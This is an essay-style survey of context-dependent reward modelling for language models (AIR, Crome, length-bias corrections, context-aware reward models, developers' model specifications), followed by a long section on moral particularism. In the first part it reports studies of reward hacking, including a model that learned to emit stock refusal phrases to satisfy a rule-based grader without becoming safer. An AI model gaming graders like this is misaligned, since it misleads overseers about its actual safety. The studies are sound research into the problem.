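The *stop-gradient* operator sg makes training treat the anchor's current risk as a fixed number, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the open answers. The anchor may still change for other reasons, since one model answers both prompts. AIR pushes the open answers to improve if they score worse than the anchor, and to get worse if they score better, on the assumption that a better score means the model has fooled the judge. This would also hold back a model that really was better at the open prompts.

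Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on safety, moral and mathematical prompts. They grouped anchors with their open versions and counted how often the model got every prompt in a group right. The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures than the training prompts.

| Groups with every prompt right (%) | Safety | Moral | Maths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
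| Familiar prompts, ordinary training | 71.15 | 34.31 | 64.60 | 56.69 |
| Familiar prompts, symmetric penalty | 35.40 | 7.15 | 60.71 | 34.42 |
| Familiar prompts, AIR | 84.62 | 59.85 | 63.72 | 69.40 |
| New prompts, ordinary training | 13.73 | 14.71 | 40.71 | 23.05 |
| New prompts, symmetric penalty | 8.82 | 3.68 | 42.48 | 18.33 |
| New prompts, AIR | 60.78 | 47.79 | 61.06 | 56.54 |

The reported gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are in percentage points, since they are the differences between AIR and ordinary training in the last column. As the theory predicts, the symmetric penalty did more damage in safety and morality than in mathematics, where most answers are easy to check in any format. Wang, Yao and colleagues also replaced the judge for open safety prompts with a rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase. The model given ordinary training learned to produce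 the phrases without becoming safer. The AIR model also satisfied the rule, but it still did well when a real judge read its answers.

The moral results should be read differently, because the anchors and the open prompts differ in more than form. Both come from a collection called MoralChoice, but the anchors are unambiguous scenarios, while the open prompts are dilemmas that ask for a justification under uncertainty. In one open prompt, a source who is only 60% reliable tells a scientist that stressing optimistic but unverified projections would give a 70% chance of winning a grant. These odds are facts about the scientist's situation, and some people would think they affect what the scientist should do. The rise from 34% to 60% on familiar moral prompts therefore means that the model met the graders' criteria more often in both clear and unclear cases. That is a useful improvement, but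 it isn't evidence that the model learned to ignore mere wording.

Deciding what belongs to the intent takes moral judgement, even when a request is harmful. In one published example, a user wants to fake an official report to expose real pollution that local officials are covering up. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat the good motive as part of the disguise. Their model refuses to help with the forgery and suggests lawful ways to raise the alarm, which seems right. But motives often matter morally, and most people would call this one part of the user's intent.

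The safety prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do very well. Srivastava and colleagues also ran a more informative test that included harmless requests. When they used Crome to choose the best of several answers, fewer harmful requests succeeded than with the other reward models, while the refusal rate for harmless requests was similar.

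### How long should an answer be?

A long answer suits a request for a tutorial but not a request for one line. Length, like pleasure in the earlier formula, therefore counts in favour of some answers and against others. Suppose an answer scores 1 if its length is right and −1 if it is wrong, and annotators compare one long and one short answer to each prompt. If 80% of the prompts ask for tutorials and the rest ask for one line, long answers average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and short answers average −0.6.

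Counterfactual invariance to length forbids this pattern, since changing only the length of an answer changes its score. The first version of Wang, Zhao and colleagues' penalty would also penalise it, because long and short answers have different distributions of scores. The second version would not, since every preferred answer scores 1 and every rejected answer scores −1, whatever their lengths. It would still penalise a reward model that gave every long answer 1 and every short answer −1. In this idealised case, the second version does better than counterfactual invariance, the stronger condition it was meant to approximate.

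Crome's outcome depends on whether the language model lists suitable length among the qualities that matter for a question. The tied pairs teach the reward model to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. CausalRM could keep the dependence on length if it helped to predict annotators' choices. Its nearly flat scores come from mathematical solutions, where people don't usually ask for a longer answer, so they don't show whether it would keep that dependence elsewhere. AIR compares how well the model does on each prompt, not the answers themselves, so it could accept a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to another if the graders scored both correctly.

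Bu and colleagues tested two other methods for removing length bias. One (Bal) rebalances the training data, and the other (ODIN) learns separate scores for length and content and discards the length score. They also built a method of their own, ALBM, which keeps both scores and lets the prompt decide how much length counts:

score = quality + w(prompt) × length score.

This rule stays the same, but the weight it gives to length changes. The table gives each reward model's overall accuracy and how often it failed on two kinds of comparison.

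| | Overall accuracy | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Bal | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Both uniform methods made fewer mistakes where length should not have mattered, but they more than doubled their mistakes where it should have, and their overall accuracy fell. ALBM's overall accuracy did not fall. When answers were compared after RLHF, a judge preferred ALBM's in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 28%. It preferred ODIN's answers in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 31%.

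However, Bu and colleagues sorted the comparisons into the two categories by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without independently checking what each prompt called for. If an annotator fell for padding, the comparison could count as one in which length legitimately mattered. The results show that uniform correction discards something annotators respond to, but not how much of it was worth keeping. A better test would use prompts that state the desired length.

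Other researchers have also become more careful about the target. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length, and that users sometimes ask for longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims only to stop verbosity from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. It tests this by comparing a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer to the same question. A reward model can meet this standard and still prefer long tutorials, because the standard doesn't rank correct answers against each other.

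Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty caused neither of these problems. Their explanation is that several features correlate with quality and with one another, so a model that can no longer gain reward through length relies on the others instead. Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this, because the model writes different answers once the reward changes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

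### Reward models that take context into account

Some researchers give the context to the reward model instead of trying to remove its influence. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is *basic* if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances and *non-basic* otherwise. They think many, perhaps most, comparisons in RLHF require non-basic judgements. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and an annotator who isn't told has to guess. This may be one reason annotators agree only about 65% of the time.

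Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task in two: work out the context, then judge the answers in that context. Let D(c) be the true difference in value between two answers in context c, and let d(c) be the reward model's estimate of it. If the reward model guesses that the context is g when it is really c, its error satisfies

|D(c) − d(g)| ≤ |D(c) − d(c)| + |d(c) − d(g)|.

The first term on the right is the error the reward model would make even if it were given the correct context. The second is the difference that inferring the wrong context makes. A reward model that is accurate in every context it is given therefore only has to identify the right one.

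To measure the first kind of error, they used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons in which a change of context reverses the right answer. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay gives nutritional and historical facts in one context and discusses the effect on the food industry in the other. Without the context, reward models did no better than chance. Given a short description of what mattered, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 86.7% of the time, and 98.5% after training on such pairs. When it had to infer what mattered from a scenario, the figures were 74.9% and 96.2%. The last figure may overstate how well the method works, since the test cases came from the same process as the training cases.

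Existing models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them that the user wanted examples of bad answers, so worse answers should have scored higher. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still gave the originally preferred answer the higher score 86.5% of the time. The model trained on reversals did so 29.3% of the time. *MiCRo* (2025) extends the approach to individual users. It trains a component to route each request among several preference models, using about 50 examples for each attribute that users might care about.

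These methods would let a reward model prefer a long answer for one prompt and a short answer for another. But in the test with bad answers, success meant following whatever standard the context set, so someone still has to decide which contexts may set it.

### Written values

AI developers make some of these decisions in public documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version set a warm, empathetic and helpful style as the default and explained how it could change. In October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for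 more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Faithfulness is the foundation of the new version. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and it should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. Depending on the request, a faithful answer can be one line or a long tutorial. Flattering a customer to save a subscription would conflict with honesty, however well it worked.

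Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, while keeping a short list of things that Claude must never do. Those prohibitions apply in every context. Elsewhere, the concern for honesty or for the user's interests should stay constant, but the right action can vary with the case. A model that follows such a document needs to know what each value is for, because it can't work out from the wording alone how frank to be about a eulogy. OpenAI is now exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter.

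## How a moral consideration can change its force

Jonathan Dancy argues that moral considerations, such as promises and pain, do not always count on the same side. He has defended this view since a 1983 article on particularism, and at greater length in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Someone could reject it and still accept that length can count for or against an answer, depending on the request, because length is only a matter of style.

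His central thesis is *holism about reasons*. As Dancy explains in his own entry on particularism for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fact that gives us a reason in one case may give us none in another, or may even support the opposite conclusion. *Atomism about reasons* is the opposing view that a consideration that is a reason in one case is a reason on the same side in every case. An atomist and a holist can agree that it is right to break a promise to save a life. They disagree about whether the broken promise must still count against the act. (Some philosophers, including Tucker, use "atomism" for a stricter view on which the weight stays the same too.)

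### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross was an atomist in the sense used here. He called keeping promises a *prima facie duty*, meaning that keeping a promise is right if the act has no other morally significant feature. His other prima facie duties include justice, gratitude, making up for harm one has done and not harming others. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for B, who has been promised nothing. Ross did not think that one extra unit justified breaking the promise. A much larger benefit might, and Dancy adds that even an unjust act could be right if it saved Holland from flooding. For Ross, a promise still counts in favor of keeping it, and an injustice still counts against the act, even when something else outweighs them.

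Dancy agrees with Ross that many features matter and that they conflict, but asks how Ross could know that each one counts the same way everywhere. Ross answered that once we see a promise matter in one case, we can tell at once that promises must always matter. He called this process "intuitive induction". Dancy thinks the only available account of it relies on a test of relevance, by which a feature matters in a given case if it would settle the question in any case where it was the only relevant feature. A feature that passed this test once would always pass it.

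Dancy objects that every feature passes this test. If the colour of someone's shoelaces were the only relevant feature of a case, it would settle that case too. Dropping the word "relevant" doesn't help, because no act has kindness as its only feature. Dancy compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened if he had been alone on the pitch.

This removes one ground for believing in fixed directions, but it doesn't show that directions vary. For that, Dancy relies on cases.

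### A promise made under threat

*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, collects several cases from Dancy's 1993 book. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it, but not if you stole it from the library. The pain an act causes normally counts against it, but if every right action pains Satan, his pain is no reason to avoid them. Dancy's encyclopedia entry adds that the fact that an act is illegal can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. The entry also describes a torturer who is sweating. Wiping his brow would be considerate, but Dancy doesn't think this is a reason to do it.

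Dancy's 2004 book discusses a promise extracted by duress, which is easier to analyse. Suppose you have promised to drive Sam to the airport. Dancy distinguishes the fact that favours driving Sam from the facts that affect whether, and how strongly, it does so. The table gives his main labels. The examples and weights are invented, and an ordinary promise of this kind has a weight of 10.

| Role | What it does | Example | Weight of the promise |
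|---|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts in favour of the act | You promised to drive Sam | 10 |
| Enabler | Allows another fact to be a reason | You promised freely | 10 |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | Sam got the promise by threatening you | 0 |
| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | Nobody else can drive him | 15 |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | Sam says the bus would do nearly as well | 4 |

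Everything below the favourer is a modifier in the sense used earlier. Modifiers can themselves be modified. For example, if you knew that Sam was joking when he threatened you, the threat wouldn't disable the promise. A modifier might also reverse a reason. Dancy asks what we should say about someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises. If that promise binds her, and her next one is to drive Sam, then having promised Sam looks like a reason not to drive him.

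Why not treat the absence of a threat as part of the reason? Dancy's answer is that it doesn't itself count in favour of the drive. Nobody has threatened you about thousands of other journeys, and that is no reason to make them. The absence of a threat only makes it possible for the promise to count. (Defenders of principles often reply that the real reason was a freely given promise all along.)

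Disabling a reason also differs from outweighing it. Suppose you freely promised to drive Sam to the airport, but your daughter falls ill that morning, and her need for you counts 20 against the drive. You should stay at home, although the promise still counts 10 in favor of going. You would normally owe Sam a phone call, and perhaps a taxi, but you would owe him neither if he had extracted the promise at knifepoint. You may stay at home in both cases, so the difference shows only in what else you ought to do. This is good evidence that duress disables the promise, but it is not conclusive, since an atomist can say that Sam's crime cancelled any amends you owed him.

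A single fact can count both for and against an action. In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling imagine a visitor to Moscow in midwinter. The cold is a reason to wear a coat, because the coat would prevent discomfort, and a reason not to, because going without one would impress the hosts. These reasons might cancel out, in which case someone who measured only the cold's net effect would find none.

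### Default reasons

If context can change the force of any consideration, it is hard to say why pain matters more than trivia. Margaret Little, another particularist, has written that even shoelace colour or the day of the week may matter morally, given a rich enough story. Dancy himself raises the worry that, under holism, the only moral difference between causing undeserved pain and setting out on the right foot instead of the left seems to be that causing pain matters more often. He thinks there must be more to the difference than frequency.

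Dancy's solution is the *default reason*, a consideration that gives us a reason unless something prevents it. In his metaphor, some considerations "arrive switched on", though circumstances may switch them off, while others stay off until a suitable context switches them on. When a default reason counts in its usual way, we don't need to explain why. For example, that an act causes pain is plausibly a default reason against it. If pain instead counts in favour of an act, as it may when it is part of an athletic achievement, we need to explain why.

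Tucker describes the same idea in terms of weights. The *default weight* of a consideration is the weight it has apart from any context, and its *embedded weight* is the weight it has in a particular case. In the table, the promise has a default weight of 10 in every row, while its embedded weight runs from 0 to 15. So on this view, the promise's default weight stays constant even though its actual influence varies.

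Ross had earlier held, similarly, that pleasure is good unless it is undeserved or comes from a bad disposition. As McNaughton and Rawling read them, the main difference is that Ross listed the exceptions, whereas Dancy denies that anyone could list them before looking at particular cases. Ross's account of pleasure is therefore a rule that someone could write down and apply, unlike Dancy's account of promises.

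McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that the distinction between default reasons and others collapses. If default reasons are the ones that need no enablers, there aren't any, because every reason to do something needs at least the enabler that you are able to do it. We might avoid this by ignoring enablers that all reasons share. But suppose that pleasure is a reason for an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. Pleasure is then a default reason if we call sadism a disabler, but not if we call the absence of sadism an enabler. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and Dancy himself grants that the absence of an enabler disables a reason.

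This is a serious objection to default reasons as a deep fact about the nature of pain or pleasure, but it does less damage to their practical use. McKeever and Ridge allow that a pragmatic version of the distinction may work, though perhaps only for circumstances like ours. Where pain nearly always counts against an act, it is sensible to assume that it does until something suggests otherwise. However, the distinction then depends again on how often pain counts against an act, and Dancy hoped to improve on a difference in frequency.

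Tucker proposes discovering default weights by working backwards from judgements about which acts are permissible. That would take a great many judgements, since different weights can fit the same judgements, as they did for pleasure and cruelty.

### From colours to promises

According to *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, since about 2000 Dancy has relied less on moral examples than on a comparison with other kinds of reason. When something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy insists that its looking red is then no reason at all to believe that it is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

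Suppose half the objects on a table are red and half are blue, and you normally see their colours correctly 95% of the time. An object that looks red is then 95% likely to be red. If the drug swaps the two appearances, an object that looks red is only 5% likely to be red. Before you look, the probability of red is 50% even if you know about the drug, so the drug alone gives you no reason to believe the object is either colour. The drug reverses what the appearance indicates, but you work out the probabilities by the same rule.

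Dancy thinks ordinary reasons for action also vary in this way, as the protest against a bad law suggests. So do reasons in art, where a metaphor that is effective in one place may be trite in another. He argues that moral reasons must be like the rest, since it would be incredible for them alone to have a different logic. He adds that if moral reasons did work so differently, it would be odd that nobody has managed to say which reasons are the moral ones.

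This last step assumes that the variation comes from the nature of reasons rather than the subject matter of the examples. The colour example makes that assumption look doubtful, because a red appearance matters only as a proxy for the object's actual colour. Someone who believes that proxies vary while genuine values stay constant could accept everything Dancy says about the drug. In *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), Roger Crisp makes the related objection that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate.

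Reasons for belief may not all vary, either. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* points out that some philosophers would say the appearance still supports red, but the appearance and the drug together give a stronger reason for blue. This is consistent with the probabilities, which give only the combined effect. It is also much harder to imagine a drug that would reverse whatever reason we have to believe that 1 + 2 = 3, or that we exist. Dancy's argument therefore gives atomists some reason to explain why moral reasons should be special, but an atomist who can point to something special about pain has an answer.

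### Organic unities

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from this sum *organic unities*. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) introduces the idea with the example of a human life. Many people would prefer a life that gets better to one with the same days in reverse order. On the simplest view, the two lives would be equally good, because a life's value is the total value of its days.

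According to Moore, the parts of a whole keep their own value wherever they occur, even though the whole may be worth more or less than their sum. Dancy thinks that a part's own value can change. *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher 2010) compares the two views using the example of a man who takes pleasure in believing that somebody admires him. Most people would think this pleasure better if the belief is true than if the other person loathes him. For Moore's version, Fletcher assigns the pleasure a value of 5 in every case, assigns a value to each attitude the other person might have, and gives totals of 20, 3 and −10.

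The table shows how much value Moore would have to add for the combination to reach those totals. The last column shows how much value the pleasure would need for Dancy to reach the same totals by addition alone.

| The other person's attitude | Value of the attitude | Moore: pleasure | Moore: combination | Total | Dancy: pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Indifference | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
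| Loathing | −5 | 5 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

In the last row, Moore reaches −10 as −5 + 5 − 10, and Dancy as −5 − 5. The formula for pleasure and cruelty can be read in the same two ways. Pleasure in a cruel act gives −7, either as 2 − 5 − 4 or as −2 − 5. (Dancy doesn't think that values always add up, because he also allows a part to contribute less to a whole than the value it has there. The comparison doesn't need that complication.)

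*In the balance* (Fehige 2005), a review of Dancy's 2004 book, gives a case closer to Moore's own interest in punishment. Suppose you think pain is bad but pain for murderers is good. A murder might be worth −10, the murderer's pain −2, and the combination of the two +3. The total is −9, which makes a punished murder slightly less bad than an unpunished one. Dancy could get the same result by making the murderer's pain worth +1. Fehige suggests the two sides may have to stop accusing each other of being unable to describe such cases and instead argue about which description is more natural.

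In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy defends his own account by appealing to an essential link between values and reasons. The last row of the table shows why this link might matter. If the man stopped enjoying his mistaken belief, the total would rise from −10 to −5, so we seem to have a reason to want the pleasure gone. Moore must still say that the pleasure is as good as ever. On Dancy's account, the pleasure is bad in that situation, so its value matches our reason.

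Campbell Brown, in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), argues that the same link favours Moore. He thinks we need only the values things have as wholes, not the further values they have as parts. We could apply this to the man's pleasure by comparing two whole situations, one worth −10 and the other −5. That comparison gives us a reason to prefer the second, without assigning pleasure a special value in the context of loathing.

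Fletcher replies that Moore's view is no simpler, because every time Dancy gives the pleasure a new value, Moore has to evaluate a new combination. Fletcher also thinks that Moore's approach can distort what we are judging. When we learn that a punished man was innocent, we seem to change our minds about his punishment rather than start evaluating a different object. People do talk this way, but they might also say they are appalled by the punishment *of an innocent man*, which is closer to Moore's view.

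Dancy's view also requires us to say which part of a situation has changed in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* considers someone who enjoys another person's pain. Why should we say that the pleasure is bad, rather than that the pain is worse because somebody enjoyed it? Similarly, the total of −10 in the table could come from a pleasure still worth 5 and a loathing that has sunk to −15. Moore needn't choose between the parts, because he attributes the extra badness to their combination.

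Tucker defends adding up reasons by letting their weights change with context. Suppose that a benefit to Bert alone or to Ernie alone is a reason with a weight of 10, but that benefits to both have a total weight of 18. Adding fixed weights gives 20, which is wrong, but if each benefit has a weight of 9 when the other is present, addition gives the right total. Dancy rejects both parts of what he calls the kitchen-scales conception of rationality, the idea that each reason has a weight unaffected by the others and that we judge by adding the weights up. Tucker, like McNaughton and Rawling, rejects only the fixed weights. They see no obstacle to adding the weights once context has set them.

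### What could vary and what does

*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* states a strong version of holism, in which any non-moral property that gives a reason in one possible situation gives no reason, or an opposite one, in some other possible situation. A single non-moral property that always gave a reason in the same direction would refute this version.

Dancy's later position is more modest. He holds that nothing in the nature of a reason requires it to keep the same direction in every context, and that moral thought doesn't depend on reasons that do. He allows that some reasons may be invariant, but says this would be because of their particular content. As Fehige observes, Dancy officially claims only that reasons *could* vary from context to context, and showing that they do would take a further argument.

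Other philosophers have proposed considerations that always count against an act. Crisp suggests that the suffering an act causes to a non-rational being is one. McNaughton and Rawling say the same of undeserved harm to another person. In their example, someone threatens to harm several innocent people unless you harm one. The harm to that one person counts in favour of your act, as a means of preventing more harm, but it also still counts against it. To refute their claim, a holist would need a case in which the harm didn't count against the act at all, not just one in which it also counted in favour.

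McNaughton and Rawling think that some reasons always count the same way, but they concede that they have no argument that morality needs such reasons. Dancy has replied that the real question is why we would need them. Both sides could be right, since undeserved harm might always count against an act even if moral thought would be possible without such reasons.

The evidence that considerations reverse is weaker than the number of examples suggests. Tucker reports that many of the earliest cases are now widely rejected, even by holists, and offers partiality as a better one. In his example, he can save either his wife or two strangers, but not all three. If each person's welfare gave him an equal reason, he would have twice as much reason to save the strangers, yet it seems permissible to save his wife. A holist can say that being married to her strengthens the reason her welfare gives him,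 while others would count the marriage as a separate reason. But even on the holist's explanation, her welfare counts in favour of saving her whether or not they are married, so the case supports a change in weight, which Ross already accepted, rather than a reversal.

Invented cases also don't show how often reversals happen. The example of Satan's pain, for instance, isn't meant to be typical of pain. Even if a promise to drive someone to the airport counted in favour of the drive 999 times in 1,000, holism about promises would still be true because of the one exception. A test based on the assumption that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it would then give the right result for nearly all promises, but the wrong one for promises made at knifepoint.

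Holism alone doesn't justify any particular change in a consideration's force. Dancy accepts that if a consideration counts for an act in one case and against it in a broadly similar one, some other difference between the cases must explain why. If you leave Sam at home because he threatened you, you can give such an explanation. If you leave him there because you wanted to sleep late, your wish also distinguishes this case from the days when you kept your promises, but it doesn't stop a promise from counting.

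## How defenders of principles restore constancy

A threat stops a promise from counting, but a wish to sleep late does not, and a general principle could seemingly state that difference. *Generalists*, who think principles have an important role in morality, have tried to state it in several ways. Each keeps something constant, but what stays constant varies.

Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, distinguish two questions: whether a fact that is a reason in one case must be a reason in others, and whether exceptionless principles lead from plain facts to moral verdicts. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz think that reasons always count the same way but that no such principles exist. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith believe in the principles and are willing to accept that reasons vary from case to case.

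### The fuller reason

The simplest reply to Dancy is that he has described the reason incompletely. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the example of a promise to fix someone's bike. On this view, my full reason to fix it is that I made an informed, uncoerced promise to do something that isn't itself wrong, and so on. In conversation I say only "I promised", because my listener takes the rest for granted. Similarly, if the full reason to drive Sam to the airport had to be a freely given promise, Sam's threat didn't cancel a reason, because there never was one, and the full reason can still count in the same direction wherever it is present.

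The fuller description may not explain anything. Every case gets the same score under either description, as it does when we split pleasure into harmless pleasure and pleasure in cruelty, so no judgement about whether to drive Sam could give us a reason to prefer the fuller description to the shorter one.

The two descriptions are also equally unhelpful with new cases, so the generalist's fuller reason has so far only redescribed the change. Suppose Sam got the promise by lying about when the flight leaves. The holist has to decide whether the lie is another disabler, and the generalist has to decide whether a promise obtained by deception was freely given.

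Raz argues that the fuller description is still the right one. Like Dancy, he thinks that when a fact is a reason in only one of two cases, some difference between the cases must explain why. If that difference lies outside the reason, as holists hold, then some of what matters in judging an act is not part of the reasons for or against it. This seems odd if a reason is simply whatever counts. Cullity replies that the difference can belong to another reason. For example, malice is part of the reason not to do malicious things, but it doesn't follow that the absence of malice is part of the reason to go to the pub.

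Cullity also argues directly for the shorter reason. A reason must be able to motivate a rational person who knows the facts, and people are motivated by the way they explain their actions to themselves. Explanations leave out whatever is normal. If the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the harvest, their failure to flower doesn't explain this year's bird damage, even if flowers would have prevented it. Similarly, someone going to the pub for fun doesn't normally tell herself that the fun is harmless. This seems right about how people think, but a generalist could answer that reasons include conditions nobody needs to think about.

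A bigger problem for the fuller reason is how much to include in it. If it includes the facts that nobody else can drive Sam and that the bus is slow, its weight becomes constant as well as its direction. But a reason that specific will seldom occur twice, a worry McKeever and Ridge report in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If the reason includes everything relevant, the only constancy left is that identical cases get identical verdicts, which particularists never denied.

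### Principles that list their exceptions

McKeever and Ridge instead let the promise's force vary and write the variation into the principle. For example, the principle might be that a promise is a reason to act unless the promisor was threatened or deceived. They suggest that Kant, who was not a particularist, treated happiness in this way. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

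Holton gives the example of a compost heap, whose worms need a certain level of acidity. Adding alkaline material is good for the heap if it is too acidic and bad if it is already alkaline, but a gardener can still write a short rule that covers both cases. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, thinks the general point is obvious: an exceptionless principle need only sort the possible cases into those where a feature counts for an act, those where it counts against and those where it doesn't count. Such a principle is a constant rule in the sense used earlier, but it doesn't give the feature a constant direction.

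Dancy grants that holism and principles are logically compatible. But he says that if reasons can vary, it would be a "cosmic accident" for their variation to fit a principle. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same as being a pleasure free of malice, pleasure would vary in value, and the principle describing that variation would not be an accident.

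Schroeder suspects that Dancy is really targeting a narrower view, that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. A theory can reject the parallel view about wrongness and still be perfectly general. Suppose every wrong act is wrong because God has forbidden it. Then no act is wrong in itself, since lying would be permissible if God had not forbidden it, but one principle still covers every wrong act.

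None of this shows that the list of exceptions ever ends. Cullity points out that excluding sadistic pleasure isn't enough, because people can also enjoy other kinds of malice, watching harm without malice, or destroying things when nobody gets hurt. The only short way to exclude all of these may be to say that *innocuous* pleasure is a reason, but we would still have to work out which pleasures are innocuous.

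McKeever and Ridge argue that the list must be finite because practical wisdom is possible. A wise person with full information could judge correctly in new situations, they say, but only if she had a limited, fairly small number of reasons and modifiers to check. Schroeder replies that to avoid moral scepticism, we need only accept that people know some moral truths, not that anyone could judge every possible case. McKeever and Ridge also allow that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can defeat that evidence, yet people still know a great deal. Their argument gives some reason to think that the modifiers people commonly meet are few, but not that the whole list is finite.

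Holton accepts that no single finite set of finite principles covers every case, but proposes that each true verdict follows from some finite set of true principles together with the facts. This proposal faces a logical problem, because adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. If "this is a killing" and "killing is wrong" establish that an act is wrong, they still establish it when we add that the killing was in self-defence.

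Holton's solution is to add a premise, which he calls "That's it", that no further true principle and facts override the ones in the argument. The principle then becomes "if something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it". When the killing is in self-defence, the argument is still valid, but "that's it" is false. The principle has no exceptions, but only because the new clause excludes them. To know that the clause is true, we must already have considered everything else that might matter. On Holton's view, principles therefore play a large part in justifying verdicts but a very limited part in discovering them.

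### Is there a pattern to learn?

Supervenience guarantees a function from complete descriptions of cases to verdicts, but that function might be only an endless list with no pattern. Some philosophers call morality *shapeless*, meaning that right acts have nothing in common that we could express in non-moral terms.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued against this in a chapter published in 2000. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn a word such as "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply it to new cases. Jackson and his colleagues argue that the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and the learner has picked it up. Otherwise people would be responding to "a mess", and it would be incredible that they applied the word so consistently.

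The common element may be complicated. Suppose the first and second of four games share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share yet another. No single feature is common to all four games, but each has at least one of the three. A similar pattern among right acts would give us a constant rule that people can learn, even if they can't state it.

John McDowell replies that only someone with the moral concept may be able to see what the acts have in common. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch this several times and notice everything the performances have in common without understanding why they are pious. To apply "pious" to new cases, the foreigner would have to learn what people in that society care about and find fitting. On this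 view, the examples teach a way of looking at acts, and the acts may have no pattern that we could describe without it.

But a pattern may exist even if outsiders can't see it. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two claims. The weaker one is that no non-moral pattern is part of the meaning of moral words. That could be true even if moral inquiry later discovered that all right acts have, say, a certain effect on happiness. The stronger claim is that there is no such pattern to discover. Only the stronger claim threatens principles, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. He adds that words such as "pain" and "belief" may also lack any pattern that we could state without psychological terms, so shapelessness may not be unique to morality.

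Tsu offers other explanations of how people learn concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in experiments that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they learn features of typical birds rather than features that all birds share. The philosopher John Horty thinks that people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and withdraw them when they hear that the bird is a penguin. These accounts weaken the argument that right acts must share a feature, but they do less damage to the idea of a constant rule, because a set of defaults with instructions for overriding them is itself a rule. Schroeder points out that Horty's model uses general principles to predict when a fact will enable, disable, strengthen or weaken a reason.

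Another reason to expect a finite rule of some kind is that human brains are finite. Whatever procedure people use to sort acts into right and wrong therefore presumably has a finite description, though it might run to millions of pages. But this rule would describe what people *call* right, and it would capture what *is* right only if their judgements were correct.

### Justice, kindness and cruelty

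McDowell's reply suggests looking for constancy among considerations that we already describe in moral terms. Crisp observes that lying is only sometimes dishonest, and that breaking the law is sometimes unjust and sometimes what justice requires. He concludes that dishonesty and injustice are the ultimate reasons against such acts, and that they always count against them. Philosophers call words like "dishonest", "kind" and "cruel" *thick* because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. On Crisp's view, thick considerations always count in the same direction, while plainer ones can vary. The assistant that reviewed the article and the eulogy can be understood this way, since it may have been equally honest in both reviews even though its bluntness varied.

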